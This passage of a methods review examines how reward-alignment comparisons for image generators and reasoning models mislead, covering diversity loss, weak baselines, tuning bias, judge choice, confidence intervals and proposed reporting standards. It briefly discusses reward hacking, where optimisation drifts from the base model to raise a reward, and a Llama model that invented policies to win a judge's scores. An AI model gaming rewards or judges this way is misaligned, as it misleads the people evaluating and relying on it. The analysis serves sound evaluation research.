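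More recent figures show how much variety a small gain in reward can remove. In *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Zhai, Kasa and colleagues (2026) generated four images per prompt with FLUX.1, with HPSv3 as the optimised reward. They used DreamSim to measure how different the images looked and PickScore as a held-out judge. FK-Steering, VASR and DAS copy promising partial images. NegToMe pushes images apart without a reward, and SatisDive is the researchers' own method.

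| Method | HPSv3, average | HPSv3, worst of four | DreamSim | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.65 | 8.60 | 0.663 | 22.28 |
| NegToMe | 8.17 | 6.30 | 0.885 | 21.49 |
| FK-Steering | 10.07 | 9.54 | 0.306 | 22.37 |
| VASR | 10.17 | 9.99 | 0.053 | 22.40 |
| DAS | 10.26 | 10.06 | 0.059 | 22.38 |
| SatisDive | 10.03 | 9.39 | 0.555 | 22.32 |

VASR and DAS removed more than 90% of the variety, yet their PickScores rose slightly. A held-out judge therefore cannot replace a diversity measure. NegToMe had the opposite problem, as its images were the most varied but scored the lowest.

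The amount of diversity lost depends on the training method as well as the reward reached. In *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025), PPO, a standard algorithm, produced the least varied images on all four animal prompts tested. The strongest version of the paper's own method reached a higher reward than PPO and produced more varied images.

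### Drift as a sign of reward hacking

*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used CMMD to check whether a method was raising its reward by moving away from the base model. Like DNO, their method, also called MIRA, adjusts the noise that produces an image, but it penalises an estimate of how far the images have drifted. They compared both methods with 900 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 20 for each of 45 animal prompts. DNO had a CMMD of 0.281 and MIRA had 0.063.

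DNO drifted further and reached a higher aesthetic score, but in a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's images in 80% of comparisons. The researchers' own drift estimate also grew with each round of DNO and stayed near zero for MIRA. This is weaker evidence than the CMMD result, because MIRA was optimising the drift estimate but not CMMD.

Low drift doesn't guarantee better images. With SDXL and HPSv2, people preferred MIRA to DNO only 56% of the time. When Zhai, Singh and colleagues gave MIRA the same running time as DAS and used the aesthetic score as the reward, GPT-4o preferred MIRA in 38% of comparisons.

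### A change that general measures can hide

A set of portraits can vary in pose, clothing and background while the people in them become more alike. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested whether image rewards cause this. They first found starting noise that produced people of different apparent races from prompts that didn't mention race, such as "a photo of a doctor". They then optimised that noise for one reward at a time, using three one-step generators.

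They classified apparent race by comparing each image's CLIP features with those of photographs of people who had reported their own race. Their neutral baseline was a reward for fine detail that involved no training data. The middle column gives equal weight to images that started as Asian, Black and Latino.

| Optimised reward | Non-White images that became White | White images that stayed White |
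|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89% | 99% |
| ImageReward | 76% | 97% |
| CLIP | 36% | 87% |
| PickScore | 21% | 78% |
| Aesthetic score | 20% | 64% |
| Fine detail (baseline) | 20% | 90% |

The baseline suggests that about 20% of non-White images would have changed category under almost any optimisation. Maximising HPS or ImageReward changed a far larger share, while maximising PickScore or the aesthetic score did not. Minimising HPS instead of maximising it reduced the share from 89% to about 25%, which is good evidence that the reward itself caused the shift.

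PickScore increased the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

The audit's race classifier relies on CLIP, which was also one of the rewards, and the audit tested only noise optimisation. Best-of-N has less freedom to change an image, so its effect might be smaller. But Abdel Magid and colleagues also found that HPS and ImageReward generally scored White people highest in closely matched images, so best-of-N could shift results in the same direction.

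LPIPS and FID don't directly measure changes in how often an attribute appears. If an attribute matters, researchers should count how often it appears before and after optimisation. Closeness to the base model isn't enough to show diversity either, because base models often produce a narrow range of people.

### When one good output is enough

Some users want only one good image. They lose nothing if a second attempt would have produced almost the same picture, so penalizing a method for similar images would be unreasonable in their case. The same is true of a question with one correct answer, where less variety may just mean fewer mistakes.

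Diversity should count when a user chooses among several outputs, such as a designer comparing poster layouts. It also matters if someone plans to run best-of-N on the tuned model, since selecting from near-copies achieves little. It matters too when many people use the same model, even if each wants only one output. Each reader may prefer the tuned Olmo model's story to the pretrained model's, but together they get a much narrower range of stories. Finally, it matters when the prompt leaves out a detail that the model shouldn't always fill in the same way, such as a doctor's race.

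### Comparing at equal reward or equal distance

At their standard settings, FK-Steering has the higher reward and SatisDive the greater variety, so neither is clearly better. Adding the two scores would not show which is better, because the result depends on an arbitrary weight. A sum also allows extra variety to make up for a bad image, as Zhai, Kasa and colleagues point out.

They instead varied each method's strength and compared the two at equal DreamSim. SatisDive's worst image scored higher at every level of diversity that both methods reached, by up to 0.43 points on HPSv3. This result is much clearer, though it still relies on the optimised reward. At the standard settings, SatisDive scored slightly lower than FK-Steering on PickScore, a separate judge. Plotting PickScore against DreamSim would show whether SatisDive's lead at equal diversity holds under that judge too.

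Comparing methods at equal reward suits users who need a certain level of quality. Researchers tune each method to reach that level, preferably on a held-out judge, and then compare diversity and distance from the base model. A developer who wants to preserve the base model's behaviour can instead compare methods at equal distance to see which improves quality most. For a method that aims at the tilted distribution with a stated $\lambda$, the KL formula gives a direct answer whenever researchers can estimate its terms.

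Models trained with the same settings can end up at different distances from their base models. Jena and colleagues found that a KL penalty of 10 worked well for SDXL, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that strength and did best at 0.1. Researchers therefore have to measure distance by comparing outputs with those of the base model, using the same prompts and the same number of outputs for each method. They should also measure the distance between two separate sets of base-model outputs, because a method that scores no higher than that has not measurably departed from the base model.

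## How much of a reported gap comes from weak baselines, tuning and chance?

Weak baselines, uneven tuning and chance can put one method several points ahead of another that is equally good. In one case, two separate groups re-tested a published model and found almost none of its reported gain. The clearest evidence comes from language models trained with reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. Their answers are checked against an answer key, so an overgenerous judge can't explain why a gain disappears on re-testing.

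### Reasoning gains, measured again

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much scores depend on the way researchers run a test. One of their benchmarks, AIME 2024, is a competition paper with 30 problems, so each extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. A small model called R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% over ten runs that differed only in random seed, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Other details of the set-up also moved scores:

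| What they changed | Largest change in score |
|---|---|
| Temperature, which sets how random the choice of tokens is | 15 points |
| Top-p, which excludes unlikely tokens | 8 points |
| Computer cluster, on AIME 2024 | 8 points |
| Evaluation software, on AIME 2024 | 4.5 points |

Chance explains part of the last two figures. Even on identical machines, the highest and lowest of five ten-run averages would typically differ by about four points. The software test used only three seeds per model, and the second model's score did not change.

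Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested published models on the same software and hardware, using the best sampling settings for each model and ten seeds on the smallest benchmarks. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), Tu, Xuan and colleagues later ran a similar check with 32 attempts per problem. The three trained models in this table all started from R1-Distill-1.5B.

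| Model | AIME 2024, published | AIME 2024, Hochlehnert and colleagues | AIME 2024, Tu and colleagues | AIME 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | | 28.7 | | 22.3 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 | 24.7 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 | 24.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 30.3 |

Scores in the two re-tests differ by no more than about three points, and both sets are below the published scores. Open-RS3's gain almost disappears in the re-tests, while DeepScaleR still gains about eight points. DeepScaleR gains as much on the newer 2025 exam, so its training worked.

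Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that most reinforcement learning on this model brought no meaningful improvement. That conclusion is slightly too strong for STILL-3, because their main chart compares each gain with the spread of single runs, and an average of ten runs varies much less than one run. STILL-3's six-point gain on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors, more than seeds alone would normally produce. But it gained only 1.7 points on AIME 2025, so the improvement may not extend to new problems.

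Gains were larger when training started from a model without instruction tuning. Three reinforcement learning methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The developer's own instruction-tuned version, which was already publicly available, scored 82.9%.

Tu and colleagues found that published scores were higher than their own in eight of 14 comparisons and lower in the other six. Most of the overstatement was on AIME 2024, where six of seven published scores were higher. They partly blame STILL-3's drop from its published score on its developers averaging 64 attempts per problem, but averaging can't be the reason because it doesn't change the expected score. Differences in prompts, software or sampling settings are more likely causes.

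### When the starting score is too low

A gain also looks larger if researchers underestimate the starting model's score. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Most reported a starting score well below the one published by the model's developer or by Hochlehnert and colleagues. In quite a few cases, even the trained model scored below the properly measured starting model. Possible causes of the low starting scores include a poor prompt format, a low limit on answer length, and software that fails to recognise correct answers. Training can fix such problems without improving the model's reasoning.

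One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 28.8 from correct ones. It put the starting score at about 49%, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. With the published final scores and the higher starting score, the gains shrink to roughly 6 and 14 points, so random rewards produce less than half of the gain from correct ones instead of three quarters.

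This correction may go too far, because Chandak and colleagues compared published figures and did not re-run the trained models, whose scores might also have risen under a better test. Their analysis leaves the true gains unknown and doesn't show that they are zero. It also isn't fully independent of the first re-evaluation, because Prabhu worked on both.

Weak baselines are common in other fields too. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning solves certain differential equations faster than standard numerical methods. Sixty of those papers under-reported how well the standard methods perform.

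A real gain can also have little to do with the reward. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues ran GRPO on a toy problem with two equally good actions, and the model shifted towards whichever action it already preferred before training. If a model's most likely answer is usually right, the same shift could raise its accuracy even with random rewards. A training run with random rewards is therefore a useful baseline, like the random preference pairs that Shen and colleagues used for inpainting.

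Memorised test problems make a model's score before training harder to interpret. When Tu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each MATH-500 problem, it still gave the right answer 58.0% of the time. That is close to the 64.3% it scored with complete problems in the other re-evaluation, so it had probably seen many of the problems in pretraining. Tu and colleagues also point out that it answered none of the shortened AIME 2025 problems, but this is weak further evidence of memorisation, since it solves only about 9% of the complete ones. Some of the gains on MATH-500 may come from recalling solutions more reliably.

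### DPO variants after equal tuning

Poor tuning weakens a baseline just as poor measurement does. DPO has many variants, most of which were introduced with a claim to beat it. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with seven of them after tuning each method in the same way. In the main tests, they chose each method's settings from at least 24 combinations of four learning rates and at least six values of $\beta$, which scales the score inside the method's loss.

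Two of the variants, ORPO and ASFT, normally combine instruction training and preference training in one stage and have no $\beta$. Both improved when Gorbatovski and colleagues gave them a separate instruction-training stage and added a $\beta$. Comparing them without these changes would have understated what they can do.

After tuning, every variant performed about as well as DPO or worse. Performance depended most on whether the loss compares two answers. Pairwise methods such as DPO train on the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer. Pointwise methods, which separately raise the probability of the preferred answer and lower that of the rejected one, generally did worse. The differences in performance appeared mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

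This is strong evidence against many claims of a better loss function, because it covers several model families and both instruction following and mathematics. It applies only to training on a fixed set of preference pairs, not to GRPO or other methods that generate new outputs during training. Language models graded the instruction-following tests, and any bias in their grading could favour some methods over others.

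Giving each method the same number of tuning runs is much fairer than tuning a new method and leaving the baseline at its default settings, though the range of values tested may still suit one method better than another. In Singh and colleagues' GRPO experiments, just doubling the learning rate came close to matching a more careful choice of training problems.

### Choosing the winner with the judge

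Tuning also biases results when researchers choose the best setting or checkpoint using the same score they later report. This is best-of-N applied to trained models instead of outputs, and selection again favors scores with upward errors. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest score will average 3.1 points above the true value. With 24 checkpoints, the excess rises to 3.9 points. Checkpoints from the same training run share some of their errors, so the real excess is usually smaller.

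Picking the best of several attempts inflates a method's score, and a competing method represented by a single published checkpoint doesn't get that increase. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave every method the same number of attempts, so selection should have inflated all the scores by similar amounts and had little effect on the ranking.

Testing the chosen checkpoint on new prompts removes only the luck of particular prompts and seeds. The judge's own errors remain, as they do with best-of-N, so a different judge also needs to score the checkpoint.

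Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, show how hard such choices can be to check. They evaluate the "best-performing model from training" but do not explain which score or prompts they used to pick it. They also used PickScore on two of the test sets to compare values of their method's two main settings, and their headline result is that the method has the best PickScore in every comparison. For several rival methods, they used checkpoints released by other groups.

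DMPO adapts DPO to diffusion models. This table shows how often PickScore rated DMPO's image above one from the standard diffusion version of DPO.

| Test prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 73.4% | 51.5% | 54.5% |
| HPS | 74.0% | 51.3% | 52.8% |
| PartiPrompts | 69.3% | 56.1% | 55.4% |

Choosing settings with PickScore is very unlikely to explain the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, where DMPO won about 70% of comparisons or more. People also preferred DMPO's images in a blind study of 100 prompts with that generator. DMPO's narrower leads on the two newer generators are much less certain, because a modest advantage from choosing settings this way could explain them. The human study did not include those generators.

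### Do the methods learn from the same information?

Even two well-tuned methods may differ because one had access to more human preferences. Lee and Ye (2025) argue that this makes head-to-head comparisons between reward-based and reward-free methods inconclusive. Their method, PCPO, trains image generators with a reward model that learned from human choices, while reward-free methods such as DPO learn from human choices directly. Limiting PCPO to one reward model removes one of its advantages, the ability to draw on several sources of preferences, but allowing several lets it learn indirectly from more human choices than its rival does.

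Researchers can remove most of this imbalance in either of two ways. They can train a reward model on a fixed set of preference pairs, use it for reinforcement learning, and train DPO on the same pairs. Or they can have one reward model choose the pairs for DPO and use that same model for reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues' DPO experiments already used a reward model to choose the pairs. With either approach, new human raters can then grade both methods without favouring the data behind either.

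Even when the methods being compared use identical preferences, PickScore gives the generator knowledge that the preference pairs don't contain, because it keeps much of what CLIP learned before any preference training. Researchers can fairly count this as a strength of the reward-based method, but they can't then credit the whole gain to its training algorithm.

Lee and Ye's own comparison came fairly close to equal information. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore alone, and some of the rival methods trained directly on versions of Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore. A more serious problem is that they had to quote the rivals' scores from other papers, which used different prompts. These are the ImageReward scores:

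| Method | Base model | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCPO | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| SSPO | −0.16 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| LPO | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| SPIN-Diffusion | 0.92 | 1.12 | 0.20 |

Every row starts from Stable Diffusion 1.5, yet the base model's score varies by 1.08 between rows, more than any method's gain. PCPO has the largest gain and SPIN-Diffusion has the highest final score, so the best method depends on which of the two we compare. Lee and Ye warn readers about this and explain that several competing methods have no public checkpoints, which kept them from testing every model on the same prompts.

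### How large a gap can chance produce?

Suppose two methods each generate one image for GenEval's 553 prompts, and each passes about 70% of them. The standard error of one score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{553}} \approx 0.019$$

or 1.9 percentage points. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 2.8 points. A gap of 3 points is then weak evidence. Two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about 28% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.4 to 8.4 points. The same arithmetic applies to PSP's 3.1-point lead over best-of-4 in human ratings on SDXL, and GenEval's own errors add further uncertainty to its scores.

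Comparing the methods prompt by prompt gives a more precise answer. Prompts that both methods pass or both fail cancel out, so only disagreements matter. If the methods disagree on a share $d$ of $n$ prompts and the gap is $\Delta$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}$$

For example, if method A passes and method B fails on 12% of the prompts, and the reverse happens on 9%, then $d = 0.21$, $\Delta = 0.03$ and the standard error falls to 1.9 points. Pairing helps most when the same prompts are hard for both methods. If their successes were unrelated, they would disagree on 42% of prompts and the standard error would still be 2.8 points.

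Using more seeds per prompt reduces the remaining random variation. In this example, suppose 0.01 of the 0.21 comes from prompts that truly suit one method better than the other, and 0.20 comes from random variation between images. With $K$ images per prompt, the standard error becomes about $\sqrt{(0.01+0.20/K)/553}$.

| Comparison | Images per method | Standard error | Size of a 3-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
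| Unpaired, one seed | 553 | 2.8 points | 1.1 standard errors |
| Paired, one seed | 553 | 1.9 points | 1.5 standard errors |
| Paired, four seeds | 2,212 | 1.0 point | 2.9 standard errors |
| Paired, ten seeds | 5,530 | 0.7 points | 4.1 standard errors |

The AIME results show why pairing and repeated runs work well together. If all 30 problems were equally hard for R1-Distill-1.5B, its score would have a standard deviation of about 8.3 points between runs. The measured standard deviation was only 4.8 points, because the model solves some problems almost every time and others almost never. Pairing removes much of this difference in difficulty from the comparison, and averaging over seeds reduces the remaining variation.

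Extra seeds can't fully replace extra prompts. In the GenEval example, even unlimited seeds would leave a standard error of 0.4 points, because some prompts suit one method better. With only 30 prompts, the standard error would be 1.8 points.

Generating more images doesn't show how much the result would change if researchers trained the model again. Suppose each method's score varies across training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run per method, the difference in scores has a standard error of at least 2.8 points, however many images each model generates. Four runs per method would halve that minimum to 1.4 points.

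## What should a fair comparison report?

Eight reporting standards would let readers check most claims that one reward alignment method beats another. Each responds to a case in which a comparison was misleading or easily could have been:

1. Label the optimised reward in every table, and take the headline result from held-out judges. When FLUX.1 was trained to draw legible words, its reward kept rising while people's votes for image quality fell.
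2. Use two held-out judges of different lineage and a blind human sample. GPT-4.1, a held-out judge, gave high scores to a Llama model that had learned to invent policies.
3. Plot results at several budgets, with best-of-N on the same axes. Five of six earlier search methods scored below best-of-4 on GenEval with every generator tested.
4. Give a full cost table. A search method for DNA used about as many network evaluations as best-of-15 but took more than three times as long.
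5. Report diversity within prompts and distance from the base model. Two samplers removed over 90% of the variety within prompts while their held-out PickScores rose slightly.
6. Re-run baselines with equal tuning. After equal tuning, none of seven DPO variants clearly beat DPO.
7. State what human data each method used, including data behind its reward model. HyperAlign trained on the same preferences as PickScore, one of its judges.
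8. Give paired confidence intervals over prompts and seeds. Open-RS3's published gain almost disappeared in a ten-seed re-test.

### What "best method" requires

A paper that introduces a useful idea shouldn't have to test every rival. A claim to be the best method needs much more evidence:

| Standard | Minimum for any paper | For a claim of "best method" |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | One held-out judge, chosen in advance | A lead on every held-out judge, or a narrower claim |
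| Judges and people | Two judges of different lineage, 100 blind pairs | A human study large enough to detect the claimed lead |
| Budgets | Best-of-N at equal time and at one other budget | Curves for the strongest rivals over the whole range claimed |
| Costs | Network evaluations, outputs scored, seconds, memory, training time | The same for every rival on the same hardware, plus tuning |
| Diversity and distance | One measure of each, with the base model's value | A comparison at equal quality |
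| Baselines | Base model and best-of-N re-run, copied numbers marked | Every rival re-run with the same number of tuning runs |
| Human data | A list of sources for each method | The same data for every method, or a claim about whole systems only |
| Uncertainty | Paired intervals, several seeds | Several training runs for each trained method |

A paper that claims a method is best should also state which quality it is best on. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) ranks 12 image generators separately on three qualities. Z-Image-Turbo came fifth on prompt match, first on perceptual quality and last on aesthetic quality.

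### Why two judges still need a human sample

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five language models judge 4,000 pairs of answers from nine chatbot systems that people had already voted on. The rank correlation between a judge's ranking of the systems and the human ranking, where 1 means the same order, was 0.89 for the two best judges and 0.17 for the worst, GPT-6 Luna.

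People's votes showed a clear winner in 23 pairings of systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each picked that winner in 22 of them and got the same one wrong, so using both judges was no better than using one. Luna reached a clear verdict in 14 and was right in seven of those. When Han and Kim required Luna and one of the better judges to agree, seven of eight verdicts were right, but the other 15 pairings had no verdict.

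A second judge can therefore filter out a poor one, but agreement between them doesn't show whether either is good, so researchers also need some human votes. Each pair of answers in this study had only one vote, so some of the disagreement was probably noise from the voters.

Judges may be more stable when they check specific requirements. *UniGenBench++* (2025) gives the judge a checklist for each prompt. On this benchmark, Gemini and human raters agreed on the top three image generators and their order, and Gemini ranked nine of the ten within one place of their human rank.

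The models that held-out judges are built on matter as well as the number of judges. *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026) optimises PickScore and reports two held-out scores. HPSv2 rose to 0.315, compared with 0.303 for the baselines, while the aesthetic score was slightly lower, at 5.62 compared with about 5.70. Reporting both is useful, but all three scores are built on CLIP, so the paper would still need a judge built on a different model.

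### A paper that already meets several standards

In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) extend an existing training method, RAM, with a reward for diversity or closeness to the base model. They tried several strengths of RAM's own penalty for drift, trained every configuration with three seeds, and compared models at the first checkpoint that reached a given reward. They measured diversity and drift on 64 images per prompt and struck out any score whose encoder was related to a method's training reward.

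At a GenEval reward of 0.96, RAM's diversity was 0.174, compared with 0.302 for the base model. The three versions of the new method scored 0.193, 0.196 and 0.225. The headline gain of 29% over RAM comes from the highest-scoring version, which was trained on another branch of DreamSim, the measure used to score diversity. The other two versions' gains of 11% and 13% are more independent evidence.

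The comparison with RAM is much stronger than usual, but each of the other methods is represented by a single checkpoint. The largest omissions are a best-of-N baseline and a blind human study.

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) shows why it is important to measure diversity within prompts. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore kept 85% of the base model's diversity with an empty prompt, but only 52% within ordinary prompts.

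### A reporting table

This blank table covers the eight standards. Each further method gets its own column.

| | Base model | Best-of-N | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings tried | | | |
| Human data used, directly or through the reward | | | |
| Training GPU-hours | | | |
| Network evaluations per returned output | | | |
| Outputs scored per returned output | | | |
| Seconds per returned output, with hardware | | | |
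| Peak memory | | | |
| Optimised reward, with version | | | |
| Held-out judge 1, with version | | | |
| Held-out judge 2, with version | | | |
| Blind human votes, with number of pairs | | | |
| Diversity within prompts | | | |
| Distance from the base model | | | |
| Prompts, seeds and training runs | | | |

Suppose a paper introduces method M, a search guided by ImageReward. The numbers in the next two tables are invented. The judge scores are win rates against one base-model image, and human voters compare M directly with best-of-8.

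| | Base model | Best-of-8 | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings tried | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| Human data used | None | ImageReward's comparisons | ImageReward's comparisons |
| Training GPU-hours | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network evaluations | 100 | 592 | 400 |
| Outputs scored | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Seconds on one GPU | 3.0 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| Peak memory | 10 GB | 10 GB | 14 GB |
| ImageReward (optimised) | 0.40 | 1.25 | 1.45 |
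| Held-out judge 1 | 50% | 70% | 72% |
| Held-out judge 2 | 50% | 66% | 67% |
| Blind human votes, 600 pairs | | 49% | 51% |
| Diversity within prompts, relative to the base model | 100% | 92% | 60% |
| Distance from the base model (CMMD) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Prompts and seeds | 600 × 4 | 600 × 4 | 600 × 4 |

The base model's distance of 0.02 is the distance between two separate sets of its own images.

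According to the paper's abstract, M beats the base model in 90% of comparisons. Each row below changes one part of that evaluation and keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Change | M's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None: ImageReward compares M with one base-model image | 90% | 88–92% |
| Held-out judge 1 does the grading | 72% | 69–75% |
| Best-of-4 replaces the single image, for equal network evaluations | 60% | 57–63% |
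| Best-of-6 replaces best-of-4, for equal time | 56% | 53–59% |
| Best-of-N gets as much tuning as M and becomes best-of-8 with shorter runs | 53% | 50–56% |
| Held-out judge 2 does the grading | 52% | 49–55% |
| Blind raters do the grading | 51% | 47–55% |

M improves on the base model, but its lead over a well-tuned best-of-N could be due to chance. Best-of-N is the better choice for someone who wants several different images, because M loses 40% of the variety among images from the same prompt.

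The timing rows also show that M might still be useful with slower generators. M spends 6.6 of its 18.6 seconds decoding and scoring partial images. If the generator were ten times slower and those steps took the same time, M would take about as long as best-of-4, the baseline it beat 60% of the time. The researchers would have to test this, but it is a more promising claim than the one in the abstract.

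### Two precedents from other fields

*Big Claims, Small Margins* (Podstawski, 2026) audited papers that use language models to classify items in a network, for example by predicting the topics of papers linked by citations. Podstawski ran four low-compute baselines on the data splits from three studies, giving each baseline 50 trials per tuning run. One baseline, Correct & Smooth, adjusts a simple text classifier's predictions using the labels of linked items. It came within 3 points of the best published language-model result, or beat it, on 15 of 24 tasks.

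Many of the published gains were still real. The language-model result was significantly better than Correct & Smooth on 12 of the 22 tasks where a test was possible. The audit also checked 32 baseline numbers in one table and found that all of them matched an earlier paper's, with no statement that they had been copied. In another case, two papers reported scores 12.5 points apart for the same method on the same split.

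Podstawski makes six recommendations:

- Tune cheap baselines as much as the new method.
- Select settings and checkpoints on validation data only.
- Release the data split and the exact text.
- Report effect sizes with uncertainty and the number of runs.
- Mark copied numbers, and copy only when the set-up matches.
- Test every method on the same items.

All six items on the list apply to reward alignment, where best-of-N is the obvious low-compute baseline. Reward alignment also needs held-out judges and diversity measures, which classification doesn't need because it has an answer key.

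Some alignment papers already follow parts of this advice. *ReNFT* (2026) shades the training reward in its tables and marks the values it copied for a competing method that has no public code. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) lists the exact version of each reward model, because some are newer than Flow-GRPO's defaults. Without that list, readers might compare scores that share a name but come from different models.

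The second precedent automates the work of building baselines. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, gave Claude Opus 5 the data for 36 prediction tasks from papers in leading science journals. Each attempt produced one script, which could run for up to 30 minutes. They measured how much of the published method's gain the baseline recovered:

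$$\frac{\text{baseline} - \text{trivial predictor}}{\text{published method} - \text{trivial predictor}}$$

The median was 95.5%, and the automatic baseline matched or beat the published method on 12 tasks. The instructions often included the score to beat. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions. The study didn't cover generative models, so it doesn't show that an agent could build equally strong baselines for reward alignment. But an agent could at least tune best-of-N's sampler and number of steps, as long as it had no access to the final judge.

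The same fraction is useful for reward alignment, with the base model in place of the trivial predictor. It doesn't depend on where a score's zero is or what unit it uses. In Guimarães and Perona's human study, best-of-4 recovered 84%, 83% and 81% of PSP's gain on the three generators. The last figure is the least reliable because PSP's total gain on that generator was only about five points.

### Objection: human rating is costly

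Human studies can take less time than the computing they accompany. In Guimarães and Perona's study, 249 raters spent about 25 minutes each, or 104 hours in total, on 15 combinations of method and generator. Precomputing the rewards for one of those generators took 216 GPU-hours. At that rate, comparing two methods on one generator would take about 14 hours of rating.

Small leads are much more expensive to confirm. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, estimates that a 90% chance of detecting a preference takes about

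$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

votes, where $\delta$ is the distance from an even split. That is about 260 votes for a 60% preference and 1,050 for 55%. The 100 pairs in the minimum standard can reliably detect only a preference of about 66%, so they are a check for serious failures.

Lee suggests estimating $\delta$ from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. This estimate is rough, since with 50 votes the standard error is 7 percentage points. It is safer to decide in advance what size of lead would matter. Lee also recommends describing a study as underpowered when it can't reach the required number of votes, which is better than treating the methods as equal.

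Automatic ratings can reduce the number of human votes needed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes having an automatic judge rate everything and people rate a planned subsample. With a random subsample $S$ of $n$ outputs out of $N$, a simple version of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}(h_i - m_i)$$

where $h_i$ is a human rating and $m_i$ is the rating predicted from the automatic judge. The second term corrects the judge's average error.

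This method saves more human ratings when the judge agrees with people more often. If two outcomes are equally common and the judge agrees with people 65% of the time, the correlation is 0.3 and the method saves about 9% of the human ratings. At 95% agreement, the correlation is 0.9 and the saving is about 81%. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), an automatic judge agreed with people on 95.3% of 365 pass-or-fail questions about images. Checkable questions like these therefore need far fewer human ratings than questions of taste.

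For a checkable property, a small human sample is enough to confirm the judge. For a matter of taste, researchers who can't afford a full human study can still publish their results, but they shouldn't claim that people prefer their method. Cost is a poor reason to omit a second automatic judge. *GenScale* (2026) puts the cost of judging one image model on about 1,600 questions at $5 to $89.

### Objection: no single budget is neutral

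Any single compute budget favours some methods over others. For example, a very large budget suits tree search better than best-of-N. The unit also matters. M's lead fell from 60% to 56% when seconds replaced network evaluations as the measure of compute.

Under these standards, a paper should therefore report curves across compute budgets instead of results at one agreed budget. If a method leads at every budget tested, in both network evaluations and seconds, the choice of budget doesn't affect the conclusion. If the curves cross, the paper should report where and limit its claim to the budgets at which the method leads. Testing two budgets, the minimum, can show that the curves cross but not exactly where.

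### Objection: a held-out judge wears out

When many groups tune their methods to the same judge, they gradually optimise for its scores even if nobody trains on it directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends private test sets and regular new examples, but neither removes the judge's own errors.

Reporting standards should require types of judge, not particular models. Researchers should report each judge's version and when it was last checked against human judgments on similar outputs, and they should keep one judge unused until the final comparison.

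Human raters also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracked votes on 18 unchanged language models. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and 17 of the models appeared to get significantly worse. Subtracting the trend in votes on other unchanged models reduced the rise to 0.19 points. A new method's human scores are therefore not comparable with a baseline's scores from last year. People should rate outputs from the new method, the baseline and the base model in the same period.

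### Objection: sometimes the reward is the goal

If a user needs a sign to say exactly "gas next exit 2 miles", a reward for correct text measures what the user wants, so its score can reasonably be the headline result. But the software that reads the text can be wrong. *TextPecker* (2026) reports that such software often silently corrects malformed letters, which inflates the score. The score can also be too low, as when one program marked down slanted text that people could read.

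Even a perfect text score wouldn't show what happened to the rest of the picture. For this case, the standards should allow the optimised reward as the headline result, but also require a check of the text by a second reader or a human, and evidence that overall quality has not fallen by more than a stated amount.

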